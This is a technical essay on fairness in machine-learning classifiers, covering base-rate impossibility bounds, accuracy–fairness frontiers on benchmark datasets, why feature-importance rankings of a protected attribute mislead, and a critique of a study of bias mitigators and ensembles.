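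Real cases may come close to the strict kind of failure in only one group. The conference version by Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2022), *On the Impossibility of Non-trivial Accuracy in Presence of Fairness Constraints*, cites a 2018 analysis of COMPAS by Corbett-Davies and Goel. In that analysis, requiring false-positive rates to be both equal and low made the system decide almost at random about black defendants.

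### How much a tolerance helps

Pinzón and colleagues also proved that, for data with finitely many kinds of people, the achievable combinations of error and opportunity gap form a convex polygon. A designer can therefore choose at random between a constant rule and the most accurate one. As the most accurate rule is used more often, the opportunity gap and the gain in accuracy grow in proportion. If any useful classifier exists, allowing even a tiny gap makes a useful and nearly fair one possible.

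The gain may also be tiny. With the 800 applicants, allowing a gap of 5 percentage points lets the employer reject 23 disadvantaged applicants with low scores, which raises accuracy from 65% to about 65.3%. The full gain of 3.75 points requires a gap of 64 points.

Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, found a similarly shaped trade-off for equalized odds, using mutual information to measure both the violation and how much the decision reveals about the outcome. If the designer can choose between rules at random, each further step toward exact equalized odds loses at least as much information as the one before. Xu also shows that if X carries no information about A among people with the same outcome, and every outcome occurs in every group, no rule that satisfies equalized odds exactly is more informative than the best rule that ignores A. In this case, the lack of predictability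 limits the fair rule. In Xu's experiments on the Adult dataset, only rules with some violation did better than the features alone.

### Independence, separation and the base-rate gap

A useful classifier can usually satisfy equal opportunity or demographic parity on its own, but if base rates differ between groups, no useful classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and full equalized odds.

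The general forms of these criteria apply to scores and sets of features as well as yes-or-no decisions. *Independence* requires a score to have the same distribution in both groups. *Separation* requires the score to have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same true outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, independence is demographic parity and separation is equalized odds.

The conflict arises only when equalized odds is required in full, with both true-positive and false-positive rates equal across groups. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that independence is compatible with equal opportunity, which requires only equal true-positive rates. For example, the employer who knew every outcome could accept 60% of each group without rejecting anyone qualified, but the false-positive rates would be 0% in one group and 43% in the other.

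Smola and Smola measure how much of the conflict remains when both criteria hold only approximately. For a yes-or-no decision, write sₐ for the acceptance rate in group a, tₐ for the share of its qualified people whom the rule accepts, fₐ for the share of its unqualified people whom it accepts, and bₐ for its base rate. The *predictive signal* in a group is |tₐ − fₐ|, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that ignores the outcome. Let ε be the gap between the two acceptance rates, and ρ the larger of the gaps in t and f. Their bound is

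|tₐ − fₐ| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |b₁ − b₀|

The proof splits each group's acceptance rate into qualified and unqualified people, sₐ = bₐtₐ + (1 − bₐ)fₐ. Subtracting one group from the other gives

s₁ − s₀ = b₁(t₁ − t₀) + (1 − b₁)(f₁ − f₀) + (b₁ − b₀)(t₀ − f₀)

The left side is at most ε in size. The first two terms on the right are a weighted average of the violations of separation, so together they are at most ρ. The last term, which contains the signal, is therefore at most ε + ρ. Dividing by the base-rate gap gives the bound for the disadvantaged group, and exchanging the groups gives the bound for the other group.

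For the employer with base rates of 60% and 30%, a tolerance of 5 points on each criterion limits the signal to 0.10/0.30, or one-third. If the employer accepts 70% of the qualified people in a group, it must also accept at least 37% of the unqualified people. If the base rates were 60% and 55%, the same tolerances would impose no limit.

The bound also has a version for errors. If a rule satisfies equalized odds exactly, its error is at least

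(error of the better constant) × (1 − ε/|b₁ − b₀|)

When ε is 0, no fair classifier beats the better constant classifier, so fair classification is infeasible in the strict sense. The employer's better constant classifier is wrong 45% of the time. Allowing a 5-point gap in acceptance rates can remove at most one-sixth of those errors, which lowers the error rate to 37.5%. The employer can reach that rate by accepting one-sixth of the qualified people in each group and nobody else.

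This trade-off depends only on the base-rate gap. Noise limits how much signal the data contain, and the predictability of A doesn't appear in the formula. By the same equation, a rule with exact equalized odds has an acceptance gap of |b₁ − b₀| times its signal, so its acceptance gap is never larger than the base-rate gap in the data. McNamara (2019) had already proved that equalized odds partly equalizes acceptance rates under realistic assumptions, and that a comparable result holds for approximate equalized odds.

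### The theorem about checklists

The title of *The Pokémon Theorem* refers to a different result, in which predictability does matter. Suppose an auditor has a finite list of criteria, each of which compares the groups' averages of some function of the features, such as income or whether a certain classifier accepts the person. Smola and Smola proved that if the groups' features have different distributions, some other criterion is violated even when the whole list is satisfied.

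The proof represents the difference between the groups as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space. Each criterion corresponds to one direction and holds if the vector is perpendicular to it. If the vector is perpendicular to the directions of all the listed criteria, its own direction defines another criterion, which the groups violate.

The features have different distributions exactly when X carries some information about A, so the theorem applies to nearly every real dataset, even with equal base rates. Classifiers can still be useful, because the violated criterion may be one that nobody has a reason to care about, and a longer list of criteria leaves less room for a violation. In the paper's experiments, it took 2 of the best-chosen criteria on COMPAS, 12 on Adult and 30 on US census data to reduce the remaining squared difference to 10%. If the features can take only finitely many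 values, a long enough list is complete.

### The frontier on three datasets

Smola and Smola computed the best achievable signal for each level of unfairness, ε + ρ, on Adult, on 5,278 COMPAS records and on the 195,665 Californians in ACSIncome. They trained a model to predict the outcome without the protected attribute and then gave each group its own randomized threshold, so the final rules did use the attribute. They repeated this on ten random splits of each dataset.

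| Dataset and groups | Base-rate gap | Limit on the signal if ε + ρ = 0.1 | Best signal with exact separation | Acceptance gap it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | 0.199 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 13 points |
| COMPAS, Black and white defendants | 0.132 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 4 points |
| ACSIncome, white and non-white people | 0.086 | none | 0.64 | 5 points |

At this tolerance, the base-rate gap limits how accurate a fair classifier can be on Adult. On COMPAS, noise limits accuracy well before the base-rate gap does, because reoffending is hard to predict from the records.

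Up to the point of exact separation, the frontier is the straight line given by the bound. A designer can reach any point on this line by taking the best rule with exact separation and giving a random fraction of people the same decision instead, which shrinks the signal and the acceptance gap by the same factor. Past exact separation, more signal requires violating separation, and the frontier bends below the line. In all 30 combinations of dataset and split, exact separation left the harder-to-predict group with as much signal as any threshold on its scores could give, while the other group lost some.

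Rules fitted to one part of the data were somewhat less fair on the rest. At exact separation, their unfairness on the remaining records was 1.09 times the minimum for their signal on Adult, 1.87 times on COMPAS and 1.005 times on ACSIncome. The COMPAS figure is uncertain because chance could produce a ratio of up to about 2.4.

Three methods that learn supposedly fair features all fell below the bound, as they must, and most of their results were far below it. The learned features were not the main reason for the gap, because when Smola and Smola trained a new model on them and applied the group thresholds, it kept at least 93% of the original signal on every dataset. But these thresholds use the protected attribute, so the test doesn't show that the features had removed information about it.

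Exponentiated gradient, a method that turns fair training into a series of ordinary training problems, did much better. To reach the same signal as the computed rules with tight tolerances and the same objective, it needed 0.95 to 1.08 times their unfairness on Adult, up to 1.45 times on COMPAS, and up to 1.89 times on ACSIncome. A standard method for adjusting decisions after training solves the same problem as the frontier calculation, so it reaches the point of exact separation directly. Smola and Smola had expected ordinary methods to need more unfairness at tight tolerances, but report that most of the apparent shortfall came from comparing methods with different objectives.

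### When accuracy and fairness improve together

The bound seems to imply that a more accurate classifier must be less fair, but that depends on counting unequal acceptance rates as unfair. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, leave them out. They consider scores that are calibrated overall, meaning that among people with a score of 0.7, 70% have a positive outcome. Unfairness then consists of miscalibration within the groups and unequal errors between them. For yes-or-no outcomes, the weighted sum of the two equals

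(mean squared error) × (difference in the advantaged group's share between people with positive and negative outcomes)

For the employer with the aptitude test, the mean squared error is 0.167. The advantaged group makes up 67% of the qualified applicants and 36% of the unqualified ones, so the total is 0.167 × 0.303, or about 0.05. Better information would reduce the total, to 0 for an employer who knew every outcome. That employer's acceptance gap would still be 30 points, the largest that equalized odds allows with these base rates.

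Tolerances also reduce conflicts that involve calibration. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying criteria that cannot all hold exactly. The loss of accuracy can still be large, as Jiang and Dobriban found when they required four criteria at once.

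## How feature-importance rankings work and what they miss

Unlike the results so far, Feffer and colleagues' original remark about TAE and the *Titanic* depends on a ranking of features by importance. What we can learn about fairness from such a ranking depends on how a program calculates it.

### Scoring the features of a small tree

Many importance scores come from XGBoost, a widely used program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A single tree is enough to show how the scores work. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses one that predicts a patient's risk of a disease from two symptoms.

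| | No fever | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| No cough | 0 | 0 |
| Cough | 10 | 90 |

The four kinds of patient are equally common, and the tree's predictions are exactly right. It asks about cough first and then about fever.

*Gain* is the amount by which a feature's splits reduce the error on the training data. Before any split, the best prediction for everyone is the average risk of 25, with a mean squared error of 1,425. Splitting on cough separates patients with an average risk of 0 from those with an average of 50 and reduces the error by 625. Then splitting on fever removes the remaining 800. Fever therefore gets the higher score, although cough has the larger effect. A cough adds 90 to the risk of someone with a fever, while a fever adds 80 to the risk of someone with a cough.

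A feature's gain can even fall when the feature becomes more important. Suppose a cough alone carries no risk, but a cough with a fever carries a risk of 80. In the version of the tree that Lundberg and colleagues use, the tree splits on fever first, and cough has a gain of 800. Adding 10 to the risk of everyone with a cough moves cough to the top of the tree and lowers its gain to 625. They conclude that gain is not a reliable measure of importance.

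"Gain" also has two meanings. Some tools report the total, but ELI5, a library for explaining trained models, reports the average per split by default. The tree splits on fever in both branches, and one of those splits has almost no gain, so the average is 400 for fever and 625 for cough, which reverses the ranking by total gain.

*Permutation importance* measures how much a trained model's error rises when a program shuffles one column among people whose outcomes are known. Shuffling cough gives half the patients the wrong value. Among those patients, the squared error becomes 8,100 for those with a fever and 100 for the others, so the average squared error across all patients rises by 2,050. Shuffling fever raises it by 1,600.

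*Occlusion* removes a column and retrains the model. The best model has an error of 1,025 without the cough column and 800 without the fever column.

*Shapley values* divide a single prediction among the features. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a patient with both symptoms, the prediction is 65 above the average. If the program reveals cough first, the expected risk rises from 25 to 50, so cough contributes 25. If it reveals fever first, the expected risk rises to 45, and cough then adds another 45. The Shapley value of cough is the average of the two contributions, 35, which leaves 30 for fever. With M features, the average runs over every order in which they could appear:

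φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here S is a set of features that does not include i, and f(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. To score a feature for a whole dataset, programs usually average its absolute Shapley values over all people.

| Score | Question it answers | Cough | Fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | How much did all splits on the feature reduce the training error? | 625 | 800 |
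| Average gain | How much did a typical split on it reduce the training error? | 625 | 400 |
| Permutation | How much does this model's accuracy depend on it? | 2,050 | 1,600 |
| Occlusion | How much worse would a model without it be? | 1,025 | 800 |
| Shapley | How far does it move the predictions? | 25 | 20 |

### What the rank of a protected attribute measures

All these scores describe a model that predicts the outcome Y. When A is one of the inputs, its rank therefore measures how much it helps predict Y, not how well the other features could predict A. Sex would rank last in the rail company's model of late arrivals, even though first names predict it almost perfectly, and first in the blood bank's model of height, where birth month and blood group don't help predict it at all.

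*Null importance* (2026) treats the search for proxies as a separate feature-importance problem, in which the prediction target is the protected attribute instead of the outcome.

A high rank doesn't imply that fairness reduces accuracy. Suppose a clinic uses a program to diagnose anemia from a blood test. The normal range is lower for women than for men, so the program needs the patient's sex as an input, and sex may rank second only to the test result. But if anemia is equally common in both sexes, diagnosing every patient correctly satisfies demographic parity, so fairness doesn't reduce accuracy. Sex is important here because the same test result can be normal for a woman and low for a man, even though the base rates are equal.

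### When a proxy takes the credit

A's rank isn't even a reliable measure of its predictive power, because the model can use proxies instead of A. Suppose that 60% of male and 30% of female applicants are qualified, as before, and half of each group holds a certificate.

| Chance of being qualified | Certificate | No certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 50% |
| Women | 40% | 20% |

The best prediction is 45%, adjusted up or down by 15 points for sex and 10 points for the certificate. The Shapley scores are also 15 and 10 points, so sex ranks first.

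If the data also includes a column for the applicant's salutation, Mr. or Ms., which duplicates sex exactly, the model can put the 15 points on either column or split them between the two without changing its predictions. The table gives the scores for sex. The permutation and occlusion scores are the rise in mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000.

| | No salutation column | Credit shared equally | Salutation takes all |
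|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley score of sex (certificate: 10) | 15 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Permutation score of sex (certificate: 20) | 45 | 11 | 0 |
| Occlusion score of sex (certificate: 10) | 22.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap between men's and women's average predictions | 30 points | 30 points | 30 points |

Sex falls from first place to below the certificate, although its information influences the predictions exactly as much as before. Under permutation, some of the credit disappears. When sex and salutation share the weight, they score 11 each, so their total is half of what sex scored alone. Under occlusion, both score zero because each can replace the other. Khodadadian and colleagues describe the opposite error, which comes from scoring each feature by its own mutual information with the outcome. Two identical columns then both receive full credit, although either one could be removed.

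Shapley values also depend on whether revealing one feature counts as revealing others correlated with it. If revealing an applicant's sex counts as revealing the salutation too, sex receives half the credit even when the model uses only the salutation. But the fast algorithm that Lundberg and colleagues developed for trees gives zero credit to any feature on which no tree splits.

Which column gets the credit depends partly on the type of model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compare several. The lasso, a linear method that discards redundant features, keeps one of a group of correlated features and gives the others nothing. A random forest, which trains its trees independently, divides the credit almost equally. In boosted trees, such as those of XGBoost, the feature that the first tree selects has an advantage over a feature of equal value. If the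 correlation between them is ρ, the theoretical ratio of their scores is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 5.3. Caraker and colleagues treat it as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and in their experiments the measured ratio at that correlation was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

Imperfect duplicates have a similar effect. In *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, an example from the documentation of the programming library scikit-learn, a random forest diagnoses breast cancer with 97% accuracy. Shuffling any single feature of the training data lowers its accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, so every feature looks unimportant. This happens because the features are so closely correlated that the model can get the same information from other features. Keeping only one feature from each correlated cluster leaves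 the accuracy at 97%.

Occlusion can also reverse the order of features. In one case in *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026), two correlated features carried the strongest signal but scored below a weaker, uncorrelated one, because the model lost little when either of the two was missing.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that policymakers may expect companies to find strong proxies and remove them. An importance ranking is a poor tool for this because it can miss a proxy whose importance is split with other features, and it ranks any useful feature highly, whether or not that feature carries information about A.

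### Why ranks are hard to compare

A feature's rank means little unless you know how many features were ranked. Eighth place is in the middle of a list of 14 and near the top of a list of 96. The Adult census data can have either number of features, because many programs use one-hot encoding, which converts a feature with several categories into one yes-or-no column per category. For example, "relationship" becomes separate columns such as "husband" and "wife".

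The conversion also splits a feature's importance among its columns. Suppose relationship has a score of 24 and sex has a score of 10. If relationship becomes six columns with 4 points each, sex moves from second place to first, even though the people and the predictions are the same. A protected attribute with many categories, such as ethnicity, can drop in the ranking for the same reason.

Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. Caraker and colleagues averaged Shapley scores over 25 models of the German credit data. Checking account status scored 0.87, loan duration 0.44 and loan amount 0.43. The first feature scored about twice as high as the second, while the second and third were nearly tied.

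Ties of this kind make a ranking depend on chance. Training usually involves random choices, such as which rows each tree sees, determined by a number called the seed. If two correlated features are about equally useful, which one ranks higher may change with the seed. Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking can then simultaneously reflect each model correctly, stay the same for every seed, and order every pair of features. A ranking that orders every pair must put one of the two features first, and if it is the same for every seed, it contradicts any model that relies more on the other.

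In one study, researchers trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one correlated pair of features changed order in the importance ranking in more than 10% of the models. In a separate test, 10 of the 91 feature pairs in the Adult dataset and 47 of the 190 in the German credit dataset were unstable. Correlation alone doesn't make a pair unstable. A set of Lending Club loan records contained three correlated pairs but no unstable ones, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

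If a proxy and a legitimate feature are correlated and about equally important, an audit that uses a single model will rank them in an order that depends on chance. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over about 25 models and reporting a tie where the order is still uncertain. In the German credit data, an applicant's job and telephone ownership changed order in 40% of single models, but the order was stable after averaging.

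Averaging over seeds does not make different methods agree, because they measure different things. It also cannot restore the importance that A loses to a duplicate feature. If salutation and sex share the weight equally in every model, sex's average score will also be 7.5.

### Separate scores for accuracy and fairness

Importance scores usually measure a feature's effect on error or on the predictions, but the same methods can measure its effect on fairness. In *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026) give each feature one score for accuracy and another for fairness. They train one model on the original data and another on data with the feature removed or shuffled, then compare the two models' accuracy and fairness. Ordinary permutation importance, by contrast, does not retrain the model after the shuffle. A negative fairness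 score means the feature makes the predictions less fair.

The first test used simulated data with ten features. Five affected the outcome, and two of those five were also correlated with the protected attribute. As expected, all five had positive accuracy scores, and the two correlated features had strongly negative fairness scores.

Training a new model for every feature takes a long time when there are many columns, so for real data Little and colleagues trained 2,000 small models, each on a random fifth of the rows and a random fifth of the columns. They computed each feature's occlusion score by comparing the average of the models that lack it with the average of all the models.

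In the Adult dataset, which had 96 columns after one-hot encoding, "husband" had the most negative fairness score with respect to sex. Capital gains were among the best predictors of income. Weekly working hours were important for accuracy but made the predictions less fair, so removing them would trade accuracy for fairness. In the German credit dataset, which had 56 columns, the duration and amount of the loan improved accuracy without harming fairness.

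These scores are more informative than the rank of A because they show which features cause the disparity between groups. But duplicate features can make these scores misleading too, as Little and colleagues acknowledge for their permutation score. In the example with salutations, removing either sex or salutation leaves the 30-point gap unchanged, so both have a fairness score of zero, yet removing both eliminates the gap. Little and colleagues suggest shuffling correlated features together. Their small models may also reduce the problem, since about 80% of the models that contain a feature will lack any given duplicate of it. But the scores then describe models with a fifth of the columns, not the model that someone would actually use.

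Khodadadian and colleagues calculate similar scores without training a classifier. They measure how much each set of features contributes to accuracy and to discrimination, and use Shapley values to divide the result among the features. In the COMPAS criminal records, with race as the protected attribute, the number of prior offenses had by far the highest accuracy score. Age had the highest discrimination score, followed by prior offenses. When they trained a neural network with one feature missing at a time, the predictions were least biased when either age or prior offenses was left out. A single importance ranking could not have shown that the best predictor of reoffending was also one of the main sources of disparity.

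### The rank of sex in fourteen classifiers

If a high rank for A were a sign of unfairness, classifiers that rely heavily on A would be unfair, and those that don't would be fair. Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) provide evidence on this in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*. They trained 14 classifiers on four datasets, covering public health insurance, employment, law school admission and the readmission of diabetes patients. Two classifiers were ordinary, ten used sex to make their decisions fairer, and two were designed to be fair without receiving it. They then ranked the features with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any type of model.

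Four classifiers gave sex more weight than the other features. Three of them were inaccurate, and the fourth was unfair on every dataset. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the weight on sex may have caused these problems. For the unfair classifier, though, sex could rank high only because the classifier is designed to change decisions about borderline cases according to sex.

Sex ranked last for the four classifiers that had no access to it when making decisions, and two of these were among the best overall. Sex also ranked last on the employment data, but neither of the two classifiers that were never given this attribute achieved equalized odds there. A low rank is therefore compatible with both fair and unfair decisions.

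The ranks were more useful for explaining how classifiers respond to errors in the recorded sex. When Ghosh and colleagues changed the recorded sex of between 10% and 90% of people, the fairness of the two ordinary classifiers shifted on three datasets but not on the law school data, where sex had a relatively low weight. This is to be expected from a score that measures how much a classifier relies on a particular column.

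Adversarially reweighted learning is one of the two methods that never receive sex. It trains a second network to find regions of the data where the classifier makes many errors, then gives those cases more weight. On three of the four datasets, it was about as fair as methods that use sex. Ghosh and colleagues could not explain this success. They looked for proxies by fitting linear regressions with sex but found no obvious ones. The regressions could have missed combinations of features that reveal sex only when taken together.

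Their measure of fairness is another possible reason. It averages the difference in true-positive rates and the difference in false-positive rates, keeping their signs. If women's true-positive rate is 10 points higher than men's and their false-positive rate is 10 points lower, the average is zero, even though equalized odds is violated.

Ghosh and colleagues caution that other explanation methods might produce different rankings. In 2026, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on breast cancer data, ranked the features with KernelSHAP, and found that the order was unstable for 87% of feature pairs, mostly because the networks differed. This instability does not affect the last-place rank of a column that the classifier cannot read, but a small change, such as from fifth to eighth place, could be chance.

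### More informative measurements

Four measurements together give a better picture than the rank of the protected attribute A. The first is a grouped importance score, found by shuffling or removing A and its strongest proxies together so that the model can't use one column in place of another. The score measures how much the model relies on the information these columns share. It doesn't show how much of that information is about A, because a proxy such as working hours may also predict the outcome for other reasons.

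The second is the balanced error rate in predicting A from the other features. It is an average, so it can miss a proxy that applies to few people. Suppose 5% of the disadvantaged group, and nobody outside it, have some rare entry in their records. The entry identifies those people as members of the group with certainty, but a prediction based on it alone has a balanced error rate of 0.475, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

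In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, proposes looking for the single most revealing value of each feature, measured by how many times more common it is inside the group than outside it. The corrected test for disparate impact uses the same kind of ratio, but this method applies it to one feature at a time and with a much higher threshold, such as 19 instead of 1.25. In the Adult dataset, the method found the familiar proxies for sex, "husband" and "wife". Mutual information was less helpful for race, scoring "born in the United States" higher as a clue to Asian or Pacific Islander identity than "born in China", "born in India" or "born in Vietnam".

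The third measurement is the gap in base rates, which requires no model. The fourth is the fairness frontier, which takes the most work but is the only one that directly measures the accuracy lost to fairness. The table shows all four for the applicants with certificates, for an employer who may use sex in decisions.

| | Without the salutation column | With the salutation column |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of sex by Shapley score | first of two | anywhere from first to last of three |
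| Shapley score of sex and salutation together | 15 points | 15 points |
| Balanced error rate in predicting sex | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gap in base rates | 30 points | 30 points |
| Price of demographic parity | 5 points | 5 points |

The most accurate rule accepts only men with certificates and is right 65% of the time. The best rule under parity accepts everyone with a certificate and is right 60% of the time, compared with 55% for rejecting everyone. Adding the salutation as a feature makes sex perfectly predictable and can move sex from first to last in the importance ranking, but parity still lowers accuracy by five percentage points.

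## What the study of thirteen datasets found

The importance ranking behind the remark about TAE and the *Titanic* was a small part of a study in which Feffer and colleagues examined how best to combine bias mitigators with ensembles, which are groups of models that make predictions jointly. A mitigator's effect on fairness often varies widely between random splits of the same data, and ensembles are a standard way to make predictions more stable.

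### Mitigators, ensembles and two searches

The study used eight mitigators from AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit. Three change the data before training, four build fairness into the training, and one adjusts the predictions afterwards to equalize error rates rather than acceptance rates. The study left out other methods of adjusting predictions because they don't output the probabilities that some ensembles need, so it never tested the simplest way to achieve demographic parity, which is to set a separate threshold for each group.

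The study used four kinds of ensemble. Bagging trains many decision trees on random subsets of the data, and boosting trains them in sequence, as XGBoost does. Voting takes the majority decision of several different models, and stacking trains another model to combine their outputs.

The first search was a grid search, which tries every combination on a list. For each dataset, Feffer and colleagues first chose the best mitigator of each type without using ensembles. A candidate needed an average disparate impact ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, at least some correct positive decisions, and an F1 above both the mean and the median. From the candidates that met these criteria, they took the one with the highest recall, or the highest precision on the COMPAS data. Accepting everyone gives perfect recall, so this step may have favored mitigators that accept nearly everyone. They then combined the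 chosen mitigators with ensembles of up to 100 bagged or 500 boosted trees.

The study summarizes its results in a diagram of recommended configurations for practitioners. The diagram sorts datasets into four groups by whether they have at least 8,000 rows and whether their original disparate impact ratio is below 0.49. For each group, it lists the three best configurations for each goal, such as fairness or F1.

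The second search was automated and limited to 20 hours per dataset. It scored fairness from 0 (the ratio in the original data) to 1 (parity), and F1 from 0 (accepting everyone) to 1 (an ordinary XGBoost model). If either score was below 0.66, the program subtracted the shortfall from it before averaging the two. Accepting everyone therefore scores (1 − 0.66)/2 = 0.17, and so does a model that matches XGBoost's F1 but leaves the original disparity in place. A model halfway along both scales scores 0.34.

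On average across the datasets, mitigation made decisions fairer but predictions worse. On a scale from the worst to the best result for each dataset, building fairness into training raised the fairness score from 0.42 to 0.87 and lowered the F1 score from 0.70 to 0.51. Ensembles mostly made fairness more stable between splits but did not improve it on average.

### Ranks and results

Feffer and colleagues measured the predictive power of the protected attributes by training XGBoost on each dataset with five different seeds and averaging the importance scores. If a dataset had two protected attributes, they reported the higher rank.

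The table shows these ranks and the results after mitigation. Each result is an F1 score followed by a disparate impact ratio. The last column shows the configuration recommended for fairness in the diagram. MEPS is a US medical care survey with three panels, and Bank covers a Portuguese bank's marketing calls. Nursery covers applications to nursery schools in Ljubljana, and its protected attribute is the parents' standing.

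| Dataset | Rank of A | Rank as a share of columns | Rows | Original ratio | Automated search | Diagram, for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAE | 1 of 6 | 17% | 151 | 0.449 | 0.34, 1.00 | 0.58, 0.54 |
| *Titanic* | 2 of 37 | 5% | 1,309 | 0.263 | 0.73, 0.74 | 0.87, 0.36 |
| Nursery | 3 of 25 | 12% | 12,960 | 0.461 | 0.74, 1.03 | 0.78, 0.85 |
| COMPAS, violent crime | 4 of 10 | 40% | 3,377 | 0.822 | 0.25, 0.86 | 0.35, 0.76 |
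| COMPAS | 5 of 10 | 50% | 5,278 | 0.687 | 0.56, 0.94 | 0.18, 0.88 |
| Ricci | 6 of 6 | 100% | 118 | 0.498 | 0.82, 1.06 | 0.80, 0.76 |
| MEPS 21 | 10 of 138 | 7% | 15,675 | 0.451 | 0.38, 0.86 | 0.43, 0.76 |
| Bank | 17 of 51 | 33% | 45,211 | 0.840 | 0.94, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.99 |
| MEPS 20 | 18 of 138 | 13% | 17,570 | 0.488 | 0.32, 0.80 | 0.43, 0.78 |
| Adult | 19 of 100 | 19% | 48,842 | 0.277 | 0.66, 0.29 | 0.09, 0.81 |
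| German credit | 22 of 58 | 38% | 1,000 | 0.748 | 0.85, 0.99 | 0.83, 0.96 |
| MEPS 19 | 22 of 138 | 16% | 15,830 | 0.490 | 0.30, 0.83 | 0.26, 1.02 |
| Speed dating | 24 of 70 | 34% | 8,378 | 0.853 | 0.44, 1.02 | 0.48, 0.94 |

The rank and the ratio don't always describe the same groups. On Adult, sex ranks 19th, but the ratio of 0.277 covers sex and race together, with white men as the advantaged group. For sex alone, the ratio is about 0.36, based on the income shares that Zhao and Gordon reported.

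### The inference about difficult datasets

The remark about "strongly predictive" attributes explains why some datasets affected the diagram more than others. The diagram makes nine recommendations, three each for average fairness, the stability of fairness and F1. Feffer and colleagues redrew it thirteen times, leaving out one dataset each time, and counted how many recommendations changed. All nine changed without German credit, five without Bank, five without the speed-dating data, four without TAE and three without the *Titanic*. Leaving out Adult, Ricci, Nursery, MEPS 19 or either version of COMPAS changed nothing.

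The researchers observed that most of the influential datasets had original ratios near 0.8 and protected attributes that were not strongly predictive. They wrote that this implied that, with mitigation, "it is possible to fit these datasets fairly and accurately". Such datasets would supply most of the results that passed the filter, so removing one would change the diagram. The exceptions were TAE and the *Titanic*. Few of their results passed, but they influenced the recommendations for small and very unfair datasets because they were the only two in that group.

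This explanation is plausible after the fact, but the study didn't test it. Feffer and colleagues don't report how many results passed for each dataset, and they didn't compare ranks with outcomes. The filter selects the top third within each dataset. If fairness and F1 were unrelated across a dataset's configurations, about one in nine would pass, and fewer would pass if the fairest configurations were usually the least accurate. The number that pass therefore reflects how strongly fairness and F1 conflict among the configurations tried, not how good the best ones are. The violent-crime version of COMPAS also fits the explanation poorly, because its original ratio of 0.822 is the closest of all to 0.8, yet the dataset had no influence.

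In an earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Study of Modular Bias Mitigators and Ensembles*, Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues (2022) gave a different explanation without ranking any features. They wrote that fair models are easier to learn on some datasets because datasets differ in their numbers of examples and features and in their original ratios. TAE and *Titanic* also differ from the large, fairly balanced Bank data in all three respects.

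### What the ranks follow

Ranks 1 to 6 all belong to datasets with at most 37 columns, and ranks 10 to 24 all belong to datasets with at least 51. The raw rank therefore largely reflects the number of columns. Dividing by that number moves TAE from first place to sixth, behind the *Titanic*, Nursery and all three MEPS panels.

The rescaled ranks follow the original disparity instead. The seven datasets in which A ranks in the top fifth have original ratios of 0.490 or lower, and the other six have ratios of 0.498 or higher. This is expected because an attribute that is closely related to the outcome tends to rank high and also produces a wide gap in base rates. Because of this overlap, thirteen datasets are not enough to separate the effect of the rank from the effect of the base rates, especially since three of them are panels of one survey and two are versions of COMPAS. The ratio is also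 much easier to calculate, since it takes one division and no model. Feffer and colleagues left the rank out of their diagram partly because calculating it takes time.

The MEPS panels show how unstable the lower ranks are. They have the same 138 columns and similar original ratios, but race ranks 22nd in one, 18th in another and 10th in the third. The fifth-ranked feature has only 2% of the total importance in each panel, so race has at most 2%, and very small differences decide its rank.

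The protected attributes also fall in a different order by share of importance than by rank. Native English accounts for 33% of the importance in TAE, followed by the semester column at 29%. The parents' standing accounts for 7% in Nursery, sex for 5% in the violent-crime version of COMPAS, and sex for only 4% in the *Titanic* data. By share, the protected attribute in the *Titanic* data is therefore weaker than in two datasets that Feffer and colleagues did not single out as difficult.

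### Comparison with "yes to everyone"

F1 scores from different datasets are hard to compare because the score for accepting everyone depends on how common positive outcomes are. If their share is p, that score is

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In the Bank data, 5,289 of the 45,211 people are in the rarer class, according to the dataset repository OpenML. An F1 of 0.95 is plausible only if the common outcome counts as positive, so p is 88% and accepting everyone gives an F1 of 0.94. The automated search reached an F1 of 0.94 with a ratio of 1.00, and neither figure varied between splits, as would be the case if it accepted everyone.

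In the German credit data, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so predicting "yes" for everyone gives an F1 of 0.82. The next table makes the same comparison for seven datasets, using their class counts.

| Dataset | Rank of A | F1 of "yes to everyone" | F1 of the automated search | Its ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAE | 1 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| *Titanic* | 2 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Nursery | 3 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 1.03 |
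| Ricci | 6 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Bank | 17 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Adult | 19 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| German credit | 22 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

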